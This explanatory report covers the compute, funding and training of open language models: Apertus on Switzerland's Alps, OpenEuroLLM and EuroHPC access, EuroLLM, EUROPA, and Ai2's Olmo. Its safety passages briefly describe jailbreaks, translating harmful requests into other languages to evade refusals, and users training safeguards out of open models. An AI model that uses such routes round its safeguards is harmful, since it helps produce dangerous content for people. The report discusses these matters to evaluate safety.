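The figure of 6 million GPU-hours excludes failures, downtime and the slow early weeks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the run with everything working would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. About a third of that time would still not be spent training at full speed.

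Many of the problems came from sharing the machine. Thousands of GPUs read a 63-terabyte dataset from disks that other scientists were also using, and the other users' jobs made the training speed rise and fall unpredictably. The engineers moved the dataset to faster solid-state storage and kept the older disks for checkpoints, which are large files that can be written in one go. Problems they thought they had solved came back when they started training the 8-billion-parameter model, because a smaller model processes text faster and so puts more load on the storage, even with fewer servers.

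Other faults were in the software between the model and the chips:

- Main memory and GPU memory form a single pool on the GH200. The operating system left copies of files in the GPU's part, and training jobs ran out of room. Engineers had to clear the copies before each job and reject any server with less than 90% of its GPU memory free.
- A feature of Nvidia's driver that moved data between the two kinds of memory overloaded some processors, so the engineers turned it off.
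- A bug in the Linux operating system kept crashing servers. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version that CSCS had approved for Alps still contained it.
- Short control messages got stuck behind heavy data traffic on the network, which slowed the exchanges between GPUs.

None of this would matter much to someone using four GPUs. Coles and colleagues describe a case from later work on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, in which two programs on the same server sometimes tried to use the same network port. This happened about 0.6% of the time at small scale. With 256 servers, the chance that at least one fails and stops the job is 1 − 0.994²⁵⁶, or nearly 80%.

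The team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed, so a crash usually lost them less than half an hour of training. Jobs on Alps were also limited to 48 hours, so each job queued the next one and saved its work shortly before time ran out, and the next job continued from there.

Training also caused problems for others. When researchers fetched robots.txt files from very many websites, internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. If the providers had blocked CSCS's addresses, scientists in other fields would have lost access to outside services. Preparing the text for training took only about 60 server-hours but temporarily slowed the shared storage for everyone.

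CSCS could move servers between user groups by changing the servers' labels in software. This let it lend the project more GPUs as the release date approached, and keep the run going slowly when other work had priority. Coles and colleagues still advise planning for surprises, such as the storm that interrupted the lake-water cooling.

The supercomputing centre supplied much of the engineering, with help from Nvidia and HPE, which built Alps. BigScience got its engineering help mostly from Hugging Face, and the Summit group had to do more of the work alone. A university with only a grant of GPU-hours would have struggled to fix a network library or patch a driver.

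### The charter behind the alignment

After pretraining, the team fine-tuned Apertus on about 4 million instructions and answers in 149 languages. It then adjusted the model's behaviour with a method called QRPO. For each question, the team collected ten answers from Apertus and others from existing Llama and Qwen models, and a scoring model rated them all. An answer's reward is the share of Apertus's ten answers that score no higher, so one that matches or beats nine of them gets 0.9.

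Training makes answers with rewards above a threshold more likely and the rest less likely. The threshold depends on a setting that limits how far the model may change. With the team's chosen setting, the threshold is about 0.9, so only answers near or above the model's best become more likely.

The team treated questions about politics, morals or culture separately because they have no agreed right answer. It wrote the Swiss AI Charter, whose eleven articles draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity. Some articles concern everyday quality, such as using verified facts. Others deal more directly with safety, such as Article 10, which leaves ultimate control with humans and rules out "any form of self-preservation or power-seeking" by the AI.

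The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter's articles. Of those who passed an attention check and took a side, 93% to 99% agreed with each article. This agreement is reassuring but not very informative, because few people would object to accuracy or preventing harm. Respondents also ranked the articles by importance, but did not decide how a chatbot should answer a divisive question. The researchers wrote the charter before the survey and plan to let the public help revise it.

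To apply the charter, the team gave its full text to Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it rate each answer from 1 to 9. The same model had sorted the controversial questions from the ordinary ones. It agreed with human volunteers 73% of the time, while pairs of volunteers agreed with each other 66% of the time.

I find this the weakest part of Apertus's claim to openness. Anyone can read the charter and the training code, but the judgement of what counts as a Swiss answer came from a model whose training data is secret. If that model is politically biased, Apertus could have inherited some of the bias.

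### How good Apertus was

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the finished models with others available in 2025. The first four columns are percentages of correct answers. The last column is the score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and a lower score is better.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU in 15 languages | Swiss knowledge | Mathematics | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fully open* | | | | | |
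| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 69.6 | 62.7 | 67.2 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| Apertus, 8 billion | 60.9 | 55.7 | 63.1 | 18.2 | 35.2 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 77.9 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 44.3 | 22.5 |
| EuroLLM preview, 22 billion | 65.3 | 56.9 | 61.6 | 38.0 | 8.0 |
| *Open weights only* | | | | | |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 87.5 | 77.8 | 74.3 | 60.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 86.6 | 77.7 | 70.0 | 67.8 | 10.6 |

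Among fully open models, Apertus did best on questions in many languages and about particular regions. In English and mathematics, it scored lower than OLMo 2, which is less than half its size. The two company models scored well above Apertus on knowledge and mathematics, and even did better on questions about Switzerland.

Apertus beat Llama at Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which has about 60,000 speakers. When translating the standard written form into German, Apertus scored 44.7 and Llama 35.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The team had collected almost 47,000 Romansh examples for post-training. A company has little reason to do that for so few people, so Romansh is a good argument for a public model.

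The larger Apertus model also improved on the smaller one by less than its size would suggest. Before post-training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on Swiss knowledge and on a test of school science. The team suspects it set the larger model's learning rate too low, and says the tight schedule left no time for experiments to find the right value. It had carefully tested other changes on small models, which then needed 30% to 40% fewer tokens to reach the same training loss.

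The schedule left room for one large experiment late in the run, when the team tried FP8, a less precise number format that made training 26% faster. After about 300 billion tokens, the loss rose sharply, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint. The discarded training used about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than the Summit collaboration's large models combined.

Apertus had mixed safety results on HarmBench, where lower scores are safer. It scored 10.3 on direct harmful requests, compared with Llama's 24.7, but 36.2 on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they did not try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks, because users can train the safeguards out of an open model and whoever runs it should add protections around it. Users can remove the safeguards, but many people will run the model as it comes. EuroLLM and Qwen2.5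 are just as easy to download and did much better on jailbreaks.

The team also tested safety in 12 languages. Apertus did about as well in Bengali and Thai as in English, which is encouraging because translating a harmful request is a known way to get around safeguards. The tests did not cover most of the 149 languages used in post-training. Researchers also checked by hand whether the model would help with weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages. They found room for improvement, but nothing they thought should delay the release.

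### Apertus 1.5 and the critics

Some users called Apertus "unusable" within weeks of its release and said it could not answer basic questions, as Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's user community, replied that Apertus is a foundation for others to adapt, not a finished product or a rival to ChatGPT.

On 24 July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, an update to the first model. It can take in images and audio as well as text, and CSCS (2026) says it is better at reasoning, following instructions and using software tools. It can handle 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before, according to DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" but about trustworthy, transparent AI that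 organisations can build on.

The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Researchers at EPFL used it in MeditronFO, a fully open framework for medical language models. Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs it in its own newsroom to prepare local political news and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their position.

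Swissinfo reports more than four million downloads by September 2026, but Lavrovsky knew of only about 70 outside deployments and a little over a hundred adapted versions. He accepts that it is still unclear how far the model's potential is turning into real use. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds AI systems, says his firm often prefers Apertus for translation, adding, "We're not doing charity." Swissinfo concludes that version 1.5 is closing the gap with its rivals but remains weak on key tasks.

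The project can also be criticised for its cost. At the A100 cloud price, the 6 million GPU-hours for the first large model were worth about $36 million, and the team estimates electricity use at 5 gigawatt-hours. An organisation that only wants a good chatbot on its own servers could have adapted Llama or Qwen for a tiny fraction of that, and Ticino's documents would have stayed just as private with either model.

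In the project's favour, Switzerland had already bought Alps, and the run used only about 6% of its GH200s' annual capacity. The country also gained engineers who know how to train a large model. I think the spending is easiest to defend as research, because adapting Llama would not have produced a 70-billion-parameter model with public data, public checkpoints and passages planted in its training data. The spending is much harder to justify as a way of providing chatbots to public offices, at least on the first version's scores.

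Running a model for the public also takes computing time. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) reports that the organisation arranged 115,000 GPU-hours in the first month so that people outside Switzerland could use Apertus without hosting it themselves. The time came from Amazon, CSCS and public computing centres in Singapore and Australia, among others. CSCS now runs version 1.5 itself for Swiss academics.

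In June 2026 the team also released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models for cheaper hardware (Swiss AI Initiative, *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*). *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on the July update, followed in October and describes the move from text to models that reason over several kinds of input. The team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027.

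## OpenEuroLLM: a twenty-member consortium on Europe's shared supercomputers

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of 20 universities, companies and computing centres that started work in February 2025, with EU money, on open language models for all the EU's official languages. It had to find most of its computing time after it started. The European Union shares its largest supercomputers with the countries that helped pay for them, so a research group in the EU can apply to use more machines than the Swiss universities could, but has no standing claim on any of them. The Swiss universities could count on about a fifth of Alps each year because Switzerland owned it. By early December 2026, OpenEuroLLM had released one official model, Prelude 9B, which has about an eighth as many parameters as the larger Apertus model that far fewer partners built.

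### Who owns the machines and who gets the time

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers and distributes time on them. Its board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Supercomputing Infrastructure*. By February 2026 it had bought 12 machines, and it also oversees plans for larger AI data centres called gigafactories (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The founding regulation, published on EUR-Lex, commits the EU to spending up to 3.1 billion euros if the participating states contribute at least as much.

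EuroHPC owns or co-owns each machine, and a national computing centre runs it. Cineca runs Leonardo in Italy, CSC runs LUMI in Finland, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center runs MareNostrum 5, and the Jülich centre in Germany runs Jupiter. The EU's share of the time on a machine matches its share of the cost (ENCCS, 2021), which is half for the largest machines and about 35% for the smaller ones. The countries that paid the rest keep the remaining time for their own researchers.

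EuroHPC gives out most of the EU's share through competitive calls. Time is free, and any European organisation can apply if it publishes its results, including companies (EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*). Small companies and startups working on AI also have their own calls, which can take up to 30% of EuroHPC's time and don't require open results, according to ADR Association (2025). IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* lists the calls that matter most to a research group training a model:

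| Call | Deadlines in 2026 | Longest wait for a decision | Length of award |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Science and Collaborative Projects | Six, about two months apart | 1 month | 6 months |
| Regular Access | 30 March, 4 September | 4 months | 12 months |
| Extreme Scale Access | 4 May, 19 October | 6 months | 12 months |

The largest awards therefore take the longest to obtain. A team that just missed the Extreme Scale deadline in May could not apply again until October and might not get an answer until April 2027.

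EuroHPC can also give computing time to a project without a call if the project is strategic for the EU. The project sends a request to EuroHPC's executive director, who judges whether it is relevant. The Commission then gives an opinion on whether the project is strategic. If it is, the director assesses the technical side, and the governing board decides.

The main user of this route has been Destination Earth, which is building a digital replica of the planet. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) gives it 5% of EuroHPC's time on each of five machines. The rules limit all strategic projects together to 10% of EuroHPC's time, or about 5% of a machine's total time where EuroHPC holds half. The board approved the two-year award eight weeks after the request, though it was a renewal. It renewed the award again in October 2026, according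 to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*.

Strategic access is quicker to get and lasts longer than a competitive award. But scientific reviewers don't rank the project against others, and a group without political support has little chance of getting strategic access.

### A grant without the compute

Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates OpenEuroLLM, and AMD Silo AI, an AI company owned by the chipmaker AMD, co-leads it. The members come from nine countries and include the universities of Oslo, Turku and Tübingen, the companies Aleph Alpha and LightOn, the research centre AI Sweden, and the computing centres behind the four machines named above.

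The EU contributes 20.65 million euros, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*. ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* reports that the Commission provided 37.4 million euros, including 20.6 million from its Digital Europe Programme, but the 37.4 million is more likely the whole budget. Hajič (2025), in *OpenEuroLLM*, thanks national agencies for part of the money, and Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* puts the budget at about 860 million Czech koruna (roughly 35 million euros), mostly from grants.

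Neither sum would have covered the computing. Training the larger Apertus model would have cost about 36 million dollars at cloud prices, and OpenEuroLLM also had to pay staff at 20 organisations for three years.

OpenEuroLLM planned to enter EuroHPC's competitive calls in 2025 and get strategic access later. It had the STEP Seal, an EU quality label that may have helped its case but came with no computing time. By June 2025 it had won 3 million GPU-hours on Leonardo, for use between May and November, and 1.5 million on LUMI. It also had some time left over from members' earlier projects.

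Leonardo uses A100s. If they run at 30% of peak speed, slightly below what BLOOM and Apertus achieved on their chips, 3 million A100-hours provide about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than twice what BLOOM's final run used, but only a sixth of what the larger Apertus model used. The hours suited experiments better than a large final run, partly because they expired in November, before the consortium had decided on the design of its main models.

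### Small models first

The experiments used models with 2 billion parameters. The consortium worked with HPLT, a European data project, to make one set of models for different languages, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Because these models were the same size and trained on the same amount of text, researchers could compare languages and find out which benchmarks gave meaningful results in them. The models in a second set were each trained on 4 trillion tokens to test how much of the text should come from each language.

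Each model in the second set took 4.8 × 10²² FLOP to train, as much as GPT-NeoX-20B. That is about 140,000 A100-hours at 30% of peak speed, so the whole Leonardo award would have been enough to train about 20 of them.

OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) also reports that the consortium and the EuroLLM team built a collection of synthetic text, because many European languages have too little text on the web. For this collection, AI Sweden translated good English text into languages such as Swedish, Icelandic and Hungarian. The consortium also put a catalogue of training datasets on LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5, where other users can read it without storing their own copies.

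OpenEuroLLM promised at its launch to work with open communities such as LAION, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM transparent and strong AI for Europe*. Together they made MixtureVitae, a web-scale dataset whose licences permit commercial use. The consortium calls it the first such dataset to match or beat strong collections with stricter terms, including DCLM. If that holds up, groups such as the Apertus team would lose less by respecting licences. But OpenEuroLLM lists DCLM, not MixtureVitae, among its sources for Prelude 9B. A permissively licensed collection may have been too small for a training run of that length.

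### Strategic access

On 12 December 2025 the consortium announced more than 10 million GPU-hours of strategic access on LUMI, Leonardo, Jupiter and MareNostrum 5. The award came ten months into the three-year project. OpenEuroLLM (2025) says it is the first AI project to get strategic access at several EuroHPC centres.

The hours are hard to convert into FLOP because the machines have different chips and the announcement does not break down the total by machine. At 30% of peak speed, they would provide about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if they were all on Leonardo's A100s, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ if they were all on Jupiter's GH200s, the same chip that Alps uses. The larger Apertus model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is between the two estimates.

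The consortium can't combine the four machines for one large run, however, because the links between them are too slow. The hours on a single machine therefore limit the largest model it can train. LUMI has AMD chips while the others have Nvidia's, so engineers have to make their software work on both. The consortium spent part of its first year building tools that run on all the machines to avoid depending on one.

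In March 2026 Hajič said the project still faced "significant challenges, especially in securing more compute for creating the final models". The consortium planned to release an 8-billion-parameter model by summer and then use the strategic hours to train a larger one. Five days later, AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026) gave autumn as the date for the first models.

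### Prelude 9B

The resulting model, Prelude 9B, has 9.1 billion parameters. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude*, the consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens using 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, 40% more than BLOOM's final run and less than a tenth of the larger Apertus run. At 30% of peak speed, training would take 1.6 million GPU-hours, or a little over nine weeks on those GPUs.

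The model came months later than planned. The consortium had received its strategic access about a year earlier, so a shortage of compute can't fully explain the delay, unless Leonardo's operators released the hours slowly.

Prelude has about 1,100 training tokens per parameter, compared with two for BLOOM and the 20 that the Chinchilla paper recommended. That recommendation makes the best use of training compute but does not account for the compute needed to run the model. Users need less compute to run a small model trained on much more text, and Prelude fits on a single A100.

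Prelude's training text covers either 35 or 36 languages, depending on which of the consortium's pages one reads. About 80% of the text is English, mathematics and code, which leaves some 2 trillion tokens for all the other languages together. The Apertus team used about 6 trillion tokens of non-English text. Prelude's mix is surprising for a project about European languages, but the consortium may have wanted to avoid the loss of English performance seen in BigScience's small multilingual models.

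The design closely follows Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and several of the largest text collections come from American groups, including Nvidia. So a project meant to make Europe more independent in AI relies heavily on foreign research. These groups have published the work and can't take it back, so this reliance matters less than it may seem.

OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the release announcement, lists what the consortium published under a licence that allows any use:

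- the base model and copies of it saved during training;
- the training data, settings, code and logs;
- the evaluation results.

At the time of release, the data was incomplete. It covered the main phase of training but not yet the final one.

The settings specify a checkpoint every 2,400 steps, with 8.4 million tokens per step. If the team kept to this schedule, it saved about 500 checkpoints, three times as many as for each Pythia model. That would let researchers use Prelude to study how a model's behaviour develops over a much longer training run than Pythia's.

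The announcement describes the benchmark results in words, and the scores are on a separate dashboard. The consortium says that Prelude ranks "consistently among the strongest of the open models evaluated" on multilingual tests. On English tests, it claims only that the model is broadly competitive with fully open models of similar size when questions that also appeared in the training text are excluded. These are the developers' own assessments, and the English comparison omits open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama, which scored well above the fully open ones in the Apertus team's tests.

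The consortium warns that Prelude "has not been instruction-tuned, aligned, or safety-filtered", that it does not refuse any request, and that nobody should use it as a chatbot without further training and safeguards. It also warns users not to mistake fluent text for accurate text.

When it released Prelude, the consortium promised a post-trained version within a few weeks. That version was still unfinished on 3 December 2026, so OpenEuroLLM had not yet published any alignment work of its own on an official model. Its stated goals include more safety evaluations in all EU languages and alignment with the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. AI Sweden plans post-training for long documents, instruction following, chat, reasoning and software tool use, but does not mention refusals or other safeguards in those plans.

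Releasing Prelude without safeguards probably adds little risk, since people can already download more capable models and train the safeguards out of them. A base model with public data could even help research like that of O'Brien and colleagues, which tests what makes a safeguard hard to remove. The lack of safeguards matters more for the 32-billion-parameter model that the consortium has since begun. Training it on the same 10 trillion tokens as Prelude would take about 5.7 million A100-hours, three and a half times as many. The consortium has not yet shown that it can make a model safe to offer to the public.

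### EuroLLM

EuroLLM is a separate project run by about half a dozen organisations, including the universities of Edinburgh, Amsterdam and Paris-Saclay, the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, the translation company Unbabel, and Naver Labs. EuroLLM covers the 24 official EU languages and 11 others.

André Martins, who works for both Técnico and Unbabel and helps lead the project, told a EuroHPC conference in March 2025 that the EuroLLM team had won 1.68 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5 through an Extreme Scale call (Martins, 2025, *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe*). By then the team had finished models with 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. On 16 December 2025, four days after OpenEuroLLM announced its strategic access, the team launched EuroLLM-22B, more than twice the size of the model that OpenEuroLLM would release a year later.

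EuroLLM, the smaller team, had an award on MareNostrum 5 worth around 5.3 million A100-hours, more than OpenEuroLLM's 2025 award on Leonardo. This estimate accounts for MareNostrum 5's Nvidia H100 chips, which are about three times as fast as A100s. EuroLLM had also started earlier, and several of its members had already built a translation model together.

The University of Edinburgh says that EuroLLM-22B matches or beats models of similar size from around the world on multilingual tasks. In the Apertus team's tests, however, a preview version did barely better than the 8-billion-parameter Apertus on multilingual exam questions. The preview did have the best safety score in that comparison, so a small academic team can do effective post-training for safety.

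Martins reported "no big pain points" with EuroHPC, but said that faults in the connections between servers delayed large jobs, queues were sometimes long, and short time limits meant frequent restarts. He most strongly criticized the peer review of applications, arguing that AI moves so fast that "a wait of 6 months kills EU's competitiveness".

The dates support him, since in 2026 EuroHPC still allowed itself up to six months to decide on Extreme Scale applications. A team could design a model using the best published methods and find them out of date before it got access to any chips.

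Martins wanted EuroHPC to define success, identify the projects that deliver, and renew their computing time automatically. This would have helped his own team, but each automatic renewal would leave less time for newcomers, including the next project like EuroLLM. Reviewing all proposals faster would solve the same problem without this drawback, though reviewers might have less time to catch poor ones. Despite the slow process, EuroLLM won another 2 million GPU-hours on Jupiter, starting in 2026, to add speech, images and video.

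### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

In February 2026 the Commission opened a competition whose single winner would receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. Applicants had two months to propose a model with at least 400 billion parameters. The Commission named the winner on 19 June, about two months after the deadline, which was much faster than an Extreme Scale review.

The winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan AI company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Its other members are two institutes of Fraunhofer, a German applied research organisation that also belongs to OpenEuroLLM. EUROPA will release an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages.

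The Commission associates 400 billion parameters with the world's most advanced AI systems, but you can't tell much about how much training a model gets from its parameter count alone. EuroHPC suggested a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a few of the model's many parts for each token. The rule of six operations per parameter per training token then applies only to the parameters in use.

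Suppose EUROPA trains on 10 trillion tokens, as OpenEuroLLM did. For a model with 500 billion parameters at 30% of a GH200's peak speed:

- if it uses every parameter for each token, it needs 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 28 million GPU-hours;
- if it uses 30 billion of them, it needs 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.7 million GPU-hours.

Jupiter has about 24,000 GH200s, so 2.5% of the machine for a year is about 5.3 million GH200-hours. EuroHPC's other machines would add to that, but the total would still be far too little for the first design. It would be more than enough for the second, which would take less than a third of the compute used to train the larger Apertus model. EUROPA could therefore meet the Commission's size requirement with far less computation than the best commercial models used.

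aicentral, in *Sovereign Compute*, repeats a claim that this is the largest amount of compute ever offered to a European AI project. That may be true within the EU. The Swiss AI Initiative gets up to 20 million GPU-hours a year, though it divides them among many projects, and EuroHPC would need more than 90,000 GH200s for 2.5% of its capacity to equal that.

EUROPA has not released its model. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report of 30 October, gives a planned size of about 500 billion parameters and a release in 2027. On 20 October, Domyn released Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model that it trained on Leonardo with 13 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, that run took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Domyn therefore has recent experience of training on a EuroHPC machine, but at a far smaller scale than EUROPA plans. It also sells a 260-billion-parameter model to companies,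 according to Money.bg's *Ferrari на изкуствения интелект*.

### Many members or one team

The computing time OpenEuroLLM uses belongs to EuroHPC and its member countries, and a small team can apply for it too. ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model* reports that a single French cloud company trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Jupiter and two other public machines. This casts doubt on the usual argument for a large consortium, at least as a claim about chips. Magnus Sahlgren, who led language research at AI Sweden, made that argument when OpenEuroLLM got its strategic access: "No single actor can match the resources required to train models of this size" (AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM secures strategic access to multiple supercomputers* (2025)).

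The argument is stronger for people. Few teams have staff who can judge a model's answers in German, Norwegian and Finnish, the three languages in which OpenEuroLLM tested Prelude most closely. Staff at the member computing centres know their own machines, and Hajič expected this to give the project a quick start. The members also produced datasets and tools that other groups can use whether or not the consortium's own models succeed.

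A large consortium can also continue its work after losing a member. In April 2026, the Canadian company Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, a member of OpenEuroLLM, according to aicentral. The consortium later finished Prelude.

EUROPA would have more trouble if something similar happened to Domyn. Investors expect to sell their stakes eventually, and a promise to serve European independence does not prevent that, as aicentral points out about Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Domyn also has outside investors, including the Abu Dhabi group G42. A new owner could not withdraw the finished model once it was published, but a sale before then could still end the project.

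The case for backing a single project is that a very large model needs more compute in one place than Europe can give to several projects at once. One team can also choose a design without first getting 20 organisations to agree. But the Commission took a serious risk by choosing only one winner, because it has no fallback if EUROPA fails.

Hajič called creating such a model within a large consortium a challenging task, and he credited the first year's results "especially" to the core partners. BigScience, with far more participants, also left most of the training to a few engineers. Having many members does not have to slow a project down if a small group can make the technical decisions.

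EuroLLM's head start in time and compute makes it a poor test of whether smaller teams work faster. Apertus is not a clean comparison either, because its team had a national centre's staff and a machine in its own country. OpenEuroLLM's first year was slow at least partly because it had money and people before it had enough chips. Its 32-billion-parameter model should better show what 20 members can do, because the consortium began this one with tested software and computing time already secured.

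## The Allen Institute for AI: a non-profit with a publicly funded cluster

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a non-profit in Seattle with about 200 staff. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set it up in 2014. His company Vulcan and later his estate paid for it, according to GeekWire. Ai2 publishes the weights, training data and code of its Olmo language models (spelled OLMo until 2025). It was already training models on its own clusters in 2025, when it won a large US government grant towards a new one, which Nvidia also agreed to help pay for. Within a year, Ai2 had lost its chief executive and much of the team that built the models.

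### Where each generation found its compute

Ai2 trained the first OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, on two machines. One run used up to 1,024 AMD chips on LUMI, the Finnish supercomputer that OpenEuroLLM also uses. The other used 216 Nvidia A100s from MosaicML, the company behind MPT. According to *OLMo* (2024), the team wanted to check that its code worked equally well on both makers' chips. After 2 trillion tokens, the two models had nearly identical scores. The team thanks AMD and CSC, which runs LUMI, in the paper. AMD had an interest in the result because most developers train on Nvidia chips.

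For the second generation, Ai2 had two clusters of its own. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes Jupiter, which has 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips in Austin, Texas, and Augusta, which has 1,280 in Iowa. The company Cirrascale runs Jupiter (unrelated to the Jülich machine of the same name), and Google Cloud provides Augusta. The paper doesn't give the price or terms of either. With Ai2's scheduling software, researchers can usually move a job between clusters by changing one line of code, and the team used both clusters to train each of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

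The table applies the rule of six to the main models:

| Model | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | LUMI and MosaicML |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 5 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | Mostly Augusta |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 6 or 7 trillion | 1.2 or 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Ai2's clusters |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,024 H100s |

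(For the larger OLMo 2, Ai2's *Language models* gives 6 trillion tokens and the paper gives 7 trillion.)

The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 took as much compute as BLOOM's final run. It used less electricity, 257 MWh compared with an estimated 433 MWh for BLOOM, mostly because chips had improved. The largest Olmo run took about a fifth of the compute of the larger Apertus model.

### Choosing text with small experiments

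Ai2 used this compute more efficiently through midtraining, a short stage at the end of pretraining that uses carefully chosen text. For OLMo 2, the team especially wanted to improve the model's mathematical ability. To compare possible data sources, it took a 7-billion-parameter model that had finished the main stage and trained it briefly on mixtures of mathematical and ordinary web text. The 19 trials used 130 billion tokens in total, less than three full midtraining runs of 50 billion each.

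One mixture with only about 200 million tokens of mathematics raised the model's score from 28.5 to 63.5 on 200 questions from GSM8K, a test of school word problems. Another collection, with answers written as computer code, lowered the score to 25.0. When the team had those answers rewritten in plain language, the score rose to 65.5.

Some of the first gain came from training on questions similar to the test's, because that mixture included GSM8K's training questions and copies in which the team had changed the numbers.

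Like Apertus, the models are limited in their openness because some of their training text came from other models whose own training data is secret. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did the rewriting, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote another set of problems and solutions.

### Olmo 3

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained the larger model. The main stage used 5.5 trillion tokens. The team then ran midtraining twice, on 100 billion tokens each time, and merged the resulting models. Finally, they trained the merged model on another 100 billion tokens, including many long scientific papers, so that it could handle about 65,000 tokens at once.

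The main stage took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 GPU-hours. Each GPU therefore averaged 300 trillion operations per second, 30% of an H100's peak. Apertus reached 31% on similar GPUs, but its figure excludes downtime, while Ai2's includes time lost to crashes. Ai2 probably benefited from having a cluster reserved for one project.

The flagship version, Olmo 3 Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ai2 first fine-tuned it on examples of long reasoning, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a program could check, such as calculations.

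Olmo 3 Think took 56 days from the start of pretraining to the evaluation of the finished model. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that this cost $2.75 million, at $2 per H100-hour. The figure excludes the work of developing the training recipe. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates from internal research that such exploratory work can take 82% of a training effort. If that held for Olmo 3, the whole effort would have cost about $15 million.

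In December 2025 Ai2 followed it with Olmo 3.1 Think, which it trained with another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs, Data Phoenix reports. At the same price, the extra training would cost about 226,000 dollars. The model's score on IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but its score on a chat test fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3.1 with other models available in late 2025. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions.

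| Model | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fully open* | | | | | |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32 billion parameters | 78.1 | 83.3 | 57.5 | 86.4 | 68.1 |
| K2-V2, 70 billion | 70.3 | 78.4 | 64.0 | 88.4 | 57.7 |
| Apertus, 70 billion | 0.1 | 9.7 | 27.9 | 70.2 | 26.0 |
| *Open weights only* | | | | | |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 70.9 | 90.2 | 67.3 | 88.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 3 VL Thinking, 32 billion | 78.8 | 84.8 | 67.4 | 90.1 | 55.1 |
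| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 22.9 | 39.0 | 45.0 | 74.6 | 31.3 |

Olmo 3.1 was about level with the better of the two Qwen models in mathematics and followed instructions better than both, although Ai2 had trained it on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3. It was clearly behind on science questions. The gap between Olmo and Apertus mostly reflects post-training, since the Swiss team had not trained Apertus to reason at length.

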